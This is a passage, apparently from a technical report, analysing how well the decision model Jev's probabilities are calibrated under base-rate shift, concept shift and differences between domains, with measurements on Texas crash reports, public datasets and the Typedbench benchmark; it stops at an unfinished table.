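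odds_B = odds_A · [π_B / (1 − π_B)] / [π_A / (1 − π_A)]

A probability of 0.70 at company A corresponds to odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. The base-rate odds are 1 at company A and 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 at company B. Multiplying 2.33 by the ratio of the base-rate odds, 0.053/1, gives odds of 0.123 at company B, or a probability of 0.123/1.123, about 0.11.

Counting messages gives the same result. Suppose that, out of 1,000 messages at company A, the model gives a probability of 0.70 to 70 of the 500 spam messages and 30 of the 500 legitimate ones. Company B has 50 spam messages and 950 legitimate ones per thousand. At the same rates, the model gives 0.70 to 7 spam messages and 57 legitimate ones, so 11% of those 64 messages are spam. The count groups messages only by the model's stated probability, so the correction also works for a model that is calibrated at company A but whose probabilities differ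 from η for individual messages.

| Calibrated at company A (50% spam) | Correct at company B (5% spam) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 |

A pure base-rate shift changes every probability strictly between 0 and 1. This proves the stronger version of Molas's argument for such shifts, that a model can be calibrated for at most one of the two companies unless it is always certain.

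The correction subtracts 2.94 from the log-odds of every answer, so the calibration slope stays at 1 and the whole error appears in the intercept of the same regression. Temperature scaling can't correct this error, because it leaves 0.50 at 0.50 when the correct value is 0.05.

For a choice question, adjusting to new base rates means multiplying each option's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose Jev's answer for the Stripe ticket (technical 0.840, billing 0.159, sales 0.001) were calibrated for a company whose three teams receive equal numbers of tickets. At a company where billing receives 80% of the tickets and the other teams 10% each, the correct probabilities would be about 0.40 for technical and 0.60 for billing. A change in base rates can therefore change which answer is most probable, and so change the model's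 accuracy.

A company can sometimes estimate its base rate without labels. Suppose that at company A, where the answers are known, the model's average probability of spam is 0.70 for spam and 0.30 for legitimate mail. If the average over all of company B's mail is 0.32, then company B's base rate π satisfies 0.70π + 0.30(1 − π) = 0.32, which gives π = 0.05. This relies on spam looking the same at both companies. The correction also requires the base rate the model was calibrated for. Jev's customers can't look that number up, and it may not exist for a question that a customer has just invented.

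### A different meaning of the label

Two companies may receive identical mail and still disagree about whether vendor newsletters are spam. Molas excludes this case by giving his companies the same definition of spam, but Jev's customers write their own questions and judge the answers by their own standards. P(Y | s) then differs between customers, which *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) calls concept shift. The paper adds that missing variables and confounding often cause such shifts in tabular data.

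Correcting for this requires labels or a written definition of spam, because the two companies' mail is identical. Any procedure that uses only the messages and the model's probabilities must give both companies the same result. If one company labels all the newsletters as spam and the other labels none, d is 1, and the probability the procedure gives a newsletter will be off by at least 0.5 at one of the companies.

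When a model's predictions differ from human labels, it is often unclear whether the labels follow a different standard or the model is overconfident. In *Beyond Ranking*, Lin (2026) used Jev to judge how relevant texts were to search queries and compared its probabilities with human assessors' labels. In the DL21 test collection, the assessors judged only 66% of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 to be relevant. The assessors may have been stricter than the people or models that labelled Jev's training data, or Jev may be overconfident about relevance by any standard.

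Lin also fitted a two-parameter correction on 2,257 pairs from another collection, DL19, and it removed much of the error on DL21 too. The relation between Jev's scores and the assessors' labels was evidently similar in both collections. A correction fitted on one collection can therefore work on another, though this is only mild evidence because both collections pose the same kind of search task.

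### What multicalibration guarantees

The banking and software example suggests that a model should be calibrated within each domain, not only on average. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed a general form of this requirement, called multicalibration, to prevent discrimination. They describe a lender whose model gives every member of a disadvantaged group the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the group's average repayment rate, the model is perfectly calibrated on the group, yet members who would very likely repay can't get a loan.

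Multicalibration starts from a collection C of groups, which may overlap. For every group S in C and every stated probability v, the average true probability in the group must lie within a small tolerance α of v:

|E[η(s) | s in S, f(s) = v] − v| ≤ α

where f(s) is the model's output. (The full definition exempts a small fraction of each group.) If C contains the banking messages and the software tickets as separate groups, the model that returned 0.8 for both fails for any α below 0.10.

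Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated model always exists and needn't be much more complex than the tests for membership in the groups. If a circuit of size s₀ can carry out each test, and each group makes up at least a share γ of the population, then a circuit of size O(s₀/(α⁴γ)) can compute a model that is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α. Halving α multiplies this bound by 16, while halving γ only doubles it. They also give an algorithm that learns such a model from labelled cases, and show that an existing model can be made multicalibrated without becoming less accurate. A single fixed model can therefore be calibrated for many groups at once, including domains, languages and kinds of message.

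The guarantee holds only if the groups are large enough, the labelled cases come from the population in question, and a test can identify each group from the data about the individual case. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the last condition with forecasts of an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another, both accurate. On the first city's dry days, the 80% forecast looks far too high, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. Similarly, "mail received by company A" is not an identifiable group if the same message could have arrived at company B. Multicalibration therefore offers no protection in the case Molas describes, unless the text of a message shows which company received it.

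A further question is whether the guarantee extends to a population that wasn't available during training. Kim, Kern and colleagues addressed it in 2022 with what they called universal adaptability. As *Multi-CATE* (2024) defines it, a universally adaptable model estimates the average outcome with little bias on any new distribution of inputs within a broad class, even though its developers didn't know the new distribution. The idea needs only one equation. Let w(s) be the ratio of how common an input is in the new population to how common it was in the old one. Under covariate shift,

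E_new[Y − f(s)] = E_old[w(s) · (Y − f(s))]

If training makes the right-hand side small for every weighting w in some class, the model's average error is small in every new population whose w is in that class. In the example with two domains, raising the share of banking messages from 50% to 80% gives banking a weight of 1.6 and software a weight of 0.4. The right-hand side is then 0.5·1.6·0.10 − 0.5·0.4·0.10 = 0.06, which is the gap between 0.86 and 0.80. Training that included this weighting would have revealed the error before the mix changed.

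*HappyMap* (2023) explains that one normally can't estimate the weighting w without a sample from the new population. Kim and colleagues avoid this need by covering a whole class of weightings in advance. If the real w is outside the class, their model still does about as well as the best weighting within it, though even that one may not do very well.

Universal adaptability concerns only the average. A model could correctly estimate that 20% of a company's mail is spam and still be wrong about the messages it gives a probability of 0.70. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem that multicalibration itself carries over to the new population, which covers the individual probabilities too. But all these results assume P(Y | s) stays the same, so they don't apply to the spam example with its two base rates or to the dispute about newsletters. *Bridging Multicalibration* extends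 the theory to such cases by defining groups by inputs and outcomes together. The collection of groups must then include every relevant ratio between the old and new distributions of inputs and outcomes, so developers would have to anticipate how the labels might change.

### Calibrating in several domains at once

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, use a model's calibration in several known domains to predict how well it will do in unknown ones. In their example, a classifier gives patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, and 85% of these patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. The pooled figure could be exactly 90%, but the difference suggests that the classifier relies on something whose connection with the illness varies between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays. Smoking, by contrast, affects the risk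 of lung cancer in the same way at every hospital.

They call a model invariant if each stated probability corresponds to the same observed frequency in every domain, even if that frequency differs from the stated probability. They prove that a single correction can calibrate an invariant model in all the domains, and that any model calibrated in all of them is invariant. This fits Lin's finding that one correction helped with two collections.

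A model that is calibrated in each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them. Wald and colleagues need much stronger assumptions to show that calibration extends beyond mixtures. One of their theorems assumes that the outcome is binary, with the same base rate in every domain, and that the features are normally distributed given the outcome. Some features, called "spurious", are related to the outcome differently in each domain. If a linear classifier is calibrated in more than 2m domains, where m is the number of spurious features, and the domains aren't arranged in an exceptional way, then it gives the spurious features no weight and is calibrated in every new domain of the same kind. With ten spurious features, 21 such domains would be enough. Another theorem lets the distribution of causes such as smoking vary between domains, but it concerns linear regression.

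The first theorem needs its fixed base rate because, by the odds correction, no model with intermediate probabilities can be calibrated in two domains that differ only in their base rates, however many domains its developers use for training. The theorems also don't cover a transformer that reads support tickets, because it isn't linear and its features have no known division into stable and spurious ones. The evidence for such networks is experimental. Wald and colleagues trained or adjusted models for calibration across domains on four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real changes in data, and on a set of coloured digits. In each case, performance improved on unseen domains. Developers of a decision model could train it in the same way and check its calibration separately in each domain.

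### Writing the context into the state

Molas's companies get the same probability because they send the same request. In principle, they could avoid this by adding a context c to the state s, such as "about 5% of our mail is spam" or "count vendor newsletters as spam". The correct probability is then P(Y = 1 | s, c), which may well be the same function for every company. If it is, the companies differ only in how often each input occurs, and a model that computes this function is calibrated for all of them.

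A model that would return 0.70 without a stated base rate has to return 0.11 when the prompt gives a base rate of 5%. Training with a proper scoring rule teaches this only if the training data contain requests with different base rates and outcomes that match them. There is some reason to doubt that Jev learned this. Molas cites a report that Jev gave a fair coin a probability of 0.92 of landing heads, although the prompt contained the true probability. Tom's Hardware also reports that superfluous information lowers Jev's accuracy, and a base rate, though relevant, may not help a model that never learned to use it.

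The company also has to know its base rate. If it labels 200 random messages and finds that 10 are spam, its estimate is 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the true base rate is 2%, 0.70 should be replaced with 0.05, and if it is 8%, with 0.17. Even a model that used the base rate perfectly would be subject to this uncertainty.

A written definition can settle the dispute about newsletters in one sentence, provided that the model follows it. It is less useful for "How frustrated is the customer?", because two teams can read the same definition and still rate the same customer differently. The definition may reduce the difference d between their labels, but if both teams send the same request, they get the same probability, and it will be wrong for at least one of them by at least half of the remaining difference.

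### How much of "can't be calibrated" survives

Molas is right that calibration "can't hold in general". When two customers send identical requests but observe different frequencies of "yes", a fixed model must be wrong for at least one of them, however it was trained. TypeSafe can't rule out such customers, so it can't guarantee calibration for every text and question. But Molas's title, *Jev can't be calibrated*, is too strong if it means that no two customers can both get calibrated probabilities. They can if the same request has the same chance of "yes" at both and the model outputs that chance, or if the model is multicalibrated on groups that cover the differences between them.

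How much this matters depends on how clearly the text indicates the answer. In the spam example, the probability for a vague message drops from 0.70 to 0.11, while the probability for an unmistakable one drops only from 0.999 to 0.98. The second change is negligible for a company that uses the probabilities as rough guidance, but if a company automatically deletes every message scored 0.999, the share of legitimate messages among those deleted rises from 0.1% to almost 2%, about nineteen times what the model's probability implied.

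## Calibration measured across subject areas

In theory, no fixed model can be calibrated for every customer, but this doesn't show how large Jev's calibration errors are on ordinary data. TypeSafe has published no calibration figures (Rafe and Das, *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, 2026), so the available measurements come from outside researchers. Their papers are all preprints, and two of the teams that tested Jev were also presenting competing models.

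### Police reports of crashes in Texas

After a crash, a Texas police officer fills in a form with coded fields and writes an account, typically about 380 characters long. The account often mentions things the fields omit, such as the driver being on the phone. Rafe and Das, two engineers at Texas State University, used Jev 1.13.0 to extract such facts from 195,857 accounts, including a random sample of 150,000. They asked 27 questions about each account, and their calibration results cover the 16 that were nouls.

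Rafe and Das compared Jev's probabilities with two references. The first was the coded fields, which cover nine of the 16 questions. The second was a set of labels that three trained coders gave to 400 accounts. The coders read the question text given to Jev but did not see its answers, and they had to label what the account stated, not what had probably happened. Rafe and Das dropped the 49 judgments that were unclear or disputed and weighted the remaining 2,416 to represent the random sample.

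Jev's measured accuracy depended heavily on the choice of reference. On whether a driver had taken drugs, its agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.48 with the coded fields and 0.96 with the coders. Many of Jev's apparent mistakes concerned facts that the officer had described but not coded. But its expected calibration error (ECE), which ranged from 0.012 to 0.046 against the coded fields, was typically about the same against the coders. Most accounts don't mention drugs, and the two references agree on those. Jev's average probability of drug involvement was 2.5%, while the coders' labels imply a rate of 0.4%. This difference of 2.1 percentage points accounts for almost all of the question's ECE of 0.023.

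Across all 16 questions, the ECE against the coders was 0.0231. Jev's average probability of "yes" was 4.8%, but only 2.7% of the statements were true, so a safety office that estimated totals by adding up the probabilities would overcount by almost 80%. The calibration slope was 1.63, which signals underconfidence, and the intercept was −0.82, which means that the probabilities were also too high overall. Putting both numbers into the regression formula shows how they combine:

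| Jev's probability of "yes" | Frequency implied by the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 |

Below about 0.79, Jev's probabilities were too high, and above it they were slightly too low.

For rare events, a low ECE is hard to interpret without knowing how common the event is. Only 2.7% of the statements were true, so a program that answered 0 to every question would have had an ECE of 0.027, close to Jev's 0.0231. The Brier score distinguishes Jev from a constant forecast much better. Jev scored 0.0045, compared with about 0.026 for a constant forecast of 2.7%.

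Jev's minimum probability also limits its calibration on rare events. Jev returned probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned 0 in 2.4 million answers, so its average probability can't fall below 1%, even for a fact that appears in one account in a thousand. Jev's average probability that an account mentioned a pregnant person was 1.18%, while the coders found such a mention in about 0.2% of accounts. Accounts at the 0.01 minimum contributed 80% of Jev's average. Rafe and Das prove that no model with such a minimum can be calibrated for an event rarer than the minimum.

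### One pooled figure, sixteen different questions

The results vary more between individual questions than you would expect from the pooled figures. In the table, an account is flagged if Jev gave it a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that the coders confirmed, and recall is the share of true cases that Jev flagged. The last column gives the share of flagged accounts that a person would have to read for the rest to be at least 90% correct.

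| Fact stated in the account | True cases | ECE | Precision | Recall | Needs review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal involved | 1.9% | 0.015 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Hit and run | 16.1% | 0.035 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Witness cited | 5.3% | 0.055 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 19% |
| Vehicle defect | 3.9% | 0.032 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0% |
| Wrong-way driving | 1.0% | 0.046 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 72% |
| Intentional act | 0.2% | 0.035 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 68% |
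| No seat belt | 0.2% | 0.027 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 64% |

The seat belt question has a lower ECE than the hit-and-run question, yet 71% of the accounts Jev flagged for it were flagged wrongly. Jev gave each of these flagged accounts a probability above 0.5, so it was badly overconfident about them. They barely affect the ECE because they are such a small part of the sample. Jev had the opposite problem with vehicle defects, giving almost half of the true cases a probability of 0.5 or less. The figures for seat belts and intentional acts are rough because the coders found only five true cases of each.

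Rafe and Das call the last column the review budget. They chose each threshold on one half of the accounts and tested it on the other half, because a threshold looks better than it is when tested on the cases used to choose it. The budget was only 0.8% for all 16 questions together, but it ranged from 0% to 72% for single questions. A conventional target, such as an error rate below 5% over all accounts, would have required no review, because almost every answer is a correct "no". When the incomplete coded fields were used as the reference, the budget was 100% for eight of the nine comparable questions, and staff would have to read about 62,000 accounts a year. A poor reference can therefore create a lot of work even where it hardly affects the ECE.

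A two-parameter correction, again fitted on one half of the accounts and tested on the other, reduced the pooled ECE from 0.0231 to 0.0069 and brought the slope to 0.97. Correcting each question separately reduced the error for 10 of the 11 questions with at least 20 true cases, but slightly increased it for vehicle defects. So most of the error was regular enough for a simple formula to remove, given labels from the same source.

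Rafe and Das warn that they tested only one state, one model version and one set of questions. Officers elsewhere may use other phrases, and a correction fitted at one base rate will be wrong at another, as in the spam example. They recommend that other agencies refit the correction on their own labels.

### Thirty-seven public datasets

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested the same version, Jev 1.13.0, on far more subjects. They sent it 346,009 requests drawn from 37 public datasets, for less than $10. For each dataset, they wrote one request template, tried it on 20 examples and then left it unchanged. The labels come from the datasets, so their quality varies.

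On the 22 datasets with choice questions, Jev's pooled ECE was 0.028 over 279,925 answers, but three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers. When each dataset counts equally, the median ECE is also 0.028, but a few datasets with much larger errors raise the mean to 0.061. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets.

The last column of the next table shows the ECE divided by the share of wrong answers. If a model is overconfident at every level of probability, its ECE can't exceed that share, because no probability can exceed 1. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model gave every answer a probability of 1.

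| Dataset | Task | Accuracy | ECE | ECE ÷ share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | school science questions | 98.8% | 0.005 | 0.42 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 83.9% | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| Belebele | reading comprehension, 122 language varieties | 86.7% | 0.015 | 0.11 |
| IMDB | film reviews, positive or negative | 96.5% | 0.019 | 0.54 |
| CLINC150 | requests to an assistant, 151 options | 89.5% | 0.025 | 0.24 |
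| BIG-bench | mixed reasoning tasks | 81.4% | 0.026 | 0.14 |
| AG News | topics of news articles | 88.5% | 0.077 | 0.67 |
| Banking77 | requests to a bank, 77 options | 79.7% | 0.087 | 0.43 |
| PubMedQA | biomedical research questions | 78.7% | 0.129 | 0.61 |
| Financial PhraseBank | sentiment of financial news | 73.0% | 0.138 | 0.51 |
| AfriXNLI | inference between sentences, 18 languages | 64.0% | 0.165 | 0.46 |
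| Emotion | emotions in short messages | 58.5% | 0.279 | 0.67 |

The pooled figure would therefore mislead many users. Someone who expected an error of 0.028 would see ten times that when using Jev to classify emotions.

Two of the largest errors among the nouls occurred in legal and security tasks, and they had opposite causes. The task in AGB-DE is to decide whether a clause in a German consumer contract is void, and Jev's ECE was 0.264. Only 4.9% of the clauses were void, so probabilities that were too low can explain at most 0.049 of that error. The rest must come from probabilities that were too high, which puts Jev's average probability of "void" at 21% or more. On a set of 116 prompts, some of which were attempts to hijack a language model, the ECE was 0.236. Everything Jev flagged was a real attack, but it missed half of the attacks, so many of its probabilities were too low. With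 so few prompts, chance also contributes noticeably to this figure.

Deußer and colleagues sent the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. The model had an ECE of only 0.070 on AGB-DE, but it never gave a void clause a probability above 0.5.

### Other measurements of the spread

Other teams' averages fall between those two figures, 0.028 and 0.061, or slightly above the higher one. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 78.4% and an ECE of 0.053 for Jev on 11,257 questions from 36 datasets in ten domains, in English and Chinese. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports a mean ECE of 0.066 over six public datasets. Both teams had an interest in the comparison because they were presenting their own models, which did better, with ECEs of 0.015 and 0.062 respectively. Their figures for Jev are still close to those of Deußer and colleagues, who had no competing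 model.

The spread also appears in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), which compares Jev with several other systems on five datasets. Calibration depended more on the task than on the kind of system. On CLINC150, every system not trained for the task had an ECE of 0.020 or less. On HateXplain, a collection of social-media posts labelled for hate speech, the same systems had ECEs between 0.214 and 0.340.

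Jev's answers vary slightly when a user repeats a request, so part of the spread could be random. In the same paper, Jev received 500 examples from each dataset four times. The probabilities differed by as much as 0.29 between runs, but the ECE of a dataset never changed by more than 0.012. Random variation is therefore far too small to explain the difference between CLINC150 and HateXplain.

### Difficulty

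Deußer and colleagues found that ECE was highest where accuracy was lowest, with a rank correlation of −0.83 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). This is partly because a consistently overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate. The limit is 0.012 on ARC, where the model got 98.8% of answers right, and 0.415 on Emotion, where it got 58.5% right.

Difficulty limits how large the calibration error can get, but it doesn't determine how close the error comes to that limit. Dividing the error by the share of wrong answers adjusts for the limit. AG News and Emotion then have the same ratio, 0.67, although Jev was right 88.5% of the time on AG News and 58.5% on Emotion. C-Eval and BIG-bench have ratios of only 0.09 and 0.14, although Jev made more mistakes on them than on AG News. On those two, Jev's probabilities were lower when it was more likely to be wrong, by roughly the right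 amount.

A model can also avoid overconfidence on a hard task. *General Decision Models* reports that Intern-Decision-2B, a small open model, was right only 55.7% of the time but had an ECE of 0.021, less than half of Jev's. Overconfidence on some datasets may have cancelled out underconfidence on others in that figure, as in the banking and software example.

Difficulty also varies within a subject, which makes "calibrated for routing" a vague claim. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Jev 1.14 scored 99% on easy routing tasks and 56% on hard ones. On questions about whether an agent had completed its task, it scored 88% on the easy and medium levels and 20% on the hardest. Guessing would score 25% on the hardest level, but that level has only 20 questions. These are accuracy scores, but to stay calibrated, the model's probabilities for its chosen answers would have to fall as far as its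 accuracy does. Because Li and colleagues reviewed the labels, an ECE computed on these tasks would be less affected by faulty labels than most of the figures above.

### Specialised subjects and languages

Some comparisons suggest that specialised text increases calibration error. Jev's ECE for sentiment was between 0.015 and 0.038 on three sets of film reviews, but 0.138 on financial news. Its errors on biomedical research and German contract law were also large. However, the financial dataset has three options instead of two, and C-Eval, which is in Chinese and full of technical vocabulary, had one of the lowest errors.

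Medicine shows more clearly that technical vocabulary alone doesn't explain the error. *MedJev* (2026) tests a medical decision model that runs locally and is separate from TypeSafe's Jev. Its ECE was between 0.03 and 0.07 on four sets of medical questions, but rose to between 0.08 and 0.29 when it predicted patient outcomes from medical records. The largest error was for death in hospital, which occurred in 2.6% of cases. By the same reasoning as for the German contracts, the model's average predicted risk of death must have been at least 26%, about ten times the actual rate.

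Both kinds of task use medical language, but a model can learn the answer to a medical question from its training text, while a patient's outcome depends on events after the record ends and on the hospital's base rate. The tasks may also differ in question type, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base rate.

Language matters too, but the pooled figures make it hard to see how much. On Belebele, Jev's accuracy was 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde, yet the ECE over all 122 language varieties was only 0.015. Jev may have given much lower probabilities in the languages it handles badly, or errors in different languages may have cancelled out. AfriXNLI gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. Sixteen of its 18 languages are African, Jev's accuracy in those ranged from 34% to 70%, and the overall ECE was 0.165. Deußer and colleagues have published every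 response, so anyone can calculate the calibration error for each language.

### Noisy labels and unfamiliar conventions

A model can also look overconfident because the labels are wrong. Suppose that a model's answers to a yes-or-no question are right with probability c, and that a share ε of the labels is wrong at random. The answers then match the labels with probability

c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)ε = c − ε(2c − 1)

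If a perfectly calibrated model is 95% confident and 10% of the labels are wrong, its answers match only 86% of the labels, so it appears overconfident by nine percentage points. This could explain part of the calibration error on Emotion, whose labels came from hashtags.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain all of the error on HateXplain. Jev gave 45.5% of the posts a confidence of at least 0.9, and its answers matched the label for 67.4% of them. If those answers were right 95% of the time, about 31% of the labels would have to be wrong. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* also reports results for a smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on the dataset's own labels. It gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to more posts, 54.1%, and matched the label for 84.2% of those. The labels are therefore more predictable than Jev's results suggest. The trained model could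 learn where these annotators draw the line between offensive language and hate speech, while Jev had only a short description.

Unfamiliar conventions could also explain the AG News result. An article about a software company's profits could be labeled business or technology, and nothing in it shows which label the dataset's creators preferred. Jev may still give one label a high probability. The dispute about vendor newsletters involved the same problem, with a second company's convention instead of a public dataset's.

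The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. Nine of the choice datasets are multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer key, such as ARC, C-Eval and BIG-bench. Eight of them had an ECE of 0.031 or less, although accuracy ranged from 81% to 99%. Every ECE above 0.07 was on a task where Jev had to apply somebody's categories to a text. Sharma and colleagues, who used rule-based labels, even found Jev underconfident, and Rafe and Das measured a slope above 1 after removing the disputed cases. Cleaner labels may change the direction of the error as well as its size, but this is a conjecture because the studies also differ in subject and question type.

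### Exposure to the test questions

Memorisation could also explain the good results on multiple-choice questions. Many of these tests have been on the internet for years, and Jev may have seen the answers during training. A model that has memorised an answer can be both right and confident, which improves its accuracy and calibration on the test but not on a customer's data.

Deußer and colleagues found signs of this in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet Jev answered 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions correctly and 91.3% of the others. Qwen3.8-27B did clearly worse on the calculation-heavy questions (74.7% against 83.0%), as did a smaller open model. On C-Eval, by contrast, Jev did worse on calculation, and its accuracy in high-school mathematics was 59.6%, compared with 94.8% on MMLU.

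They then tried two simple tests for memorisation. When they moved every answer option to a different letter, Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%, so it had not memorised the correct letters. When they removed the question and left only the options, accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had not merely learned to recognise the right option. Neither test rules out that Jev had memorised questions together with their answers, which Deußer and colleagues consider the most plausible explanation.

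If they are right, the ECE of 0.025 on MMLU is weak evidence of how well calibrated Jev would be on new exam questions. Jev's average top-label probability on MMLU must have been within 0.025 of its accuracy, 0.918. If that average stayed the same on new questions while accuracy fell to Qwen's 0.817, the calibration error would be between about 0.08 and 0.13. The low error on C-Eval is better evidence, since Jev's results there don't show the same anomaly. Deußer and colleagues suggest changing the numbers in the calculation problems, which would make memorised answers wrong.

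## Yes-or-no, choice and score questions compared

The public datasets differ in subject and label quality as well as question type, so their results can't show how much the question type matters. Measuring this requires asking different types of questions about the same texts, or even the same fact.

### What each type has to get right

For a noul, calibration concerns a single frequency, the share of "yes" among cases with the same probability.

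For a choice question, calibration concerns the whole list of probabilities. With 77 options, almost no two cases get the same list, so testers check either the top option's probability or each option's probability separately.

The levels of a score are ordered, so it makes sense to check cumulative probabilities. Let Fₖ = p₀ + … + pₖ be the model's probability that the true level is k or lower. The score is calibrated at level k if the true level is k or lower in a fraction c of the cases where Fₖ = c. Each cut between adjacent levels is in effect a yes-or-no question, so a five-level score has four such questions.

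The ranked probability score adds up the squared errors of these cumulative probabilities:

RPS = Σₖ (Fₖ − Oₖ)², for k = 0 to K − 2

Here Oₖ is 1 if the true level is k or lower and 0 if it is higher. (Some authors divide the sum by K − 1.) In the payout ticket that Jevals recorded, Jev gave about 0.66 to "Frustrated" and 0.34 to "Angry", so its cumulative probabilities were 0, 0 and 0.66. The penalty depends on how frustrated the customer really was:

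| True level | O₀, O₁, O₂ | RPS | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Calm | 1, 1, 1 | 2.12 | 1.55 |
| 1 Mildly annoyed | 0, 1, 1 | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| 2 Frustrated | 0, 0, 1 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 3 Angry | 0, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

The Brier score treats the levels as unordered names, so "Calm" and "Mildly annoyed" get the same penalty. The ranked probability score (RPS) is almost twice as high for "Calm" as for "Mildly annoyed" because "Calm" is one level further from the correct answer. Since the RPS is a sum of Brier scores for yes-or-no questions, it is also a proper scoring rule.

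The expected level is a much weaker basis for a test. It equals Σₖ (1 − Fₖ), so errors in different cumulative probabilities can cancel. Suppose half of a company's tickets belong on level 0 of a three-level scale and half on level 2. A model that puts all its probability on level 1 is wrong about every ticket, but its expected level of 1.0 matches the true average. A model that gives 0.5 each to levels 0 and 2 also returns 1.0, and its probabilities are calibrated. The average RPS is 1.0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), which uses score questions to test Jev for anchoring, reports the probabilities alongside the expected level for this reason.

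Jev also handles small probabilities differently depending on the question type. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used seven replications of political science studies, every probability was a multiple of 0.01, and 14.8% of those in choice and score answers were exactly zero. The paper infers that these zeros stand for values below 0.005. Jev's nouls never fell below 0.01 in the Texas crash study, so a very rare event might get 0 as an option in a choice but at least 0.01 as a noul.

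Confidence values aren't interchangeable between types either. According to *JEV versus LLMs*, TypeSafe's documentation in early October 2026 defined the confidence of a choice with n options as (p_max − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), where p_max is the top-label probability. A two-option choice with a top-label probability of 0.90 has a confidence of 0.80, so it can't use the same threshold as a noul's 0.90. For the Stripe ticket, this formula gives 0.76 instead of the 0.596 in TypeSafe's quickstart, so that example must have used a different formula.

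### Coherence tests

Some relations between answers must hold whatever the labels are. The probabilities that a customer is angry and that he is not should sum to 1. A choice between "yes" and "no" should match the equivalent noul. If a score gives levels 3 and 4 a total probability of 0.30, a noul asking whether the level is at least 3 should also return 0.30. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) notes that recent studies found Jev inconsistent across logically linked questions.

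Such tests can reveal miscalibration without labels. Suppose a share f of messages are angry, and the average probabilities for "angry" and "not angry" sum to 1 + d. The correct averages are f and 1 − f, so the two errors sum to d, and at least one average is off by d/2 or more.

Coherent answers can still be miscalibrated, though. A model that always gives 0.9 to "angry" and 0.1 to "not angry" is coherent, but it is miscalibrated unless 90% of the messages are angry. Answers can also be calibrated without being coherent on individual messages. If half of the messages are angry, a model could always give 0.5 to "angry" and give the correct answer, 0 or 1, to "not angry". Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the two probabilities sum to 0.5 or 1.5 on every message.

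Jev's answers vary slightly when the same question is repeated, so small deviations need no explanation. In *JEV versus LLMs*, repeating a choice question within one run changed its probabilities by 0.006 on average, and repeating it about 47 minutes later changed them by 0.012.

### How Typedbench works

*Typedbench*, the October 2026 benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, asks all three types of question about the same texts. Seven programs, called generators, write the texts from templates and compute each label from a written rule:

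| Generator | Questions | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | team (choice), anger (noul), priority 0–4 (score) | for priority: urgency of the issue, plus 1 for anger, plus 1 for a gold or enterprise customer |
| Phishing emails | phishing (noul), kind of attack (choice), urgency 0–3 (score) | sender's domain, type of request, deadline |
| Passage retrieval | best of up to 255 passages (choice), relevant (noul), relevance 0–3 (score) | whether the passage gives the requested fact |
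| Log triage | responsible team (choice), alert an engineer (noul), severity 0–3 (score) | a team directory and an alert rule in the record |
| Policy compliance | compliant (noul), violated clause (choice), severity 0–2 (score) | numbered clauses, each minor or major |
| Guardrail intent | intent (choice), block (noul), risk 0–3 (score) | method and goal of a message to an AI assistant |
| Multilingual tickets | same as support tickets | same rule, with tickets in German, Spanish, French and Hindi |

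Sharma and colleagues ran nine test suites on six model checkpoints: Jev 1.13.0, two versions of the encoder Laya, and three sizes of the decoder Kev (0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters). The suites cover calibration, rewording, the number of options and length of the state, robustness, interference between questions, the ordering of scores, the consistency of yes-or-no answers, routing between models, and losses from acting on the probabilities. The roughly 150,000 requests to Jev cost about $5 in total.

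The main calibration suite uses 500 tickets and 500 phishing emails, with three questions about each. For samples of this size, the null ECE ranges from 0.002 for near-certain answers to 0.049 for widely spread scores, so the researchers compare questions by the ratio of measured to null ECE.

Bad labels are unlikely to distort these results much. A small model trained on other output from the same generators answered every ticket and phishing question correctly. Claude Fable 5.1, which saw only the text and the question, agreed with every label in samples from five generators and with 320 of 330 labels on guardrail intent. The lack of variety is a bigger problem. The tickets come from only 15 templates, so 500 tickets provide far less evidence than 500 independent cases would.

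### Calibration by question type

Jev was underconfident on all six questions of the main suite. The table below includes four of those questions and six from the other generators.

| Question | Type | Accuracy | ECE ÷ null ECE | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
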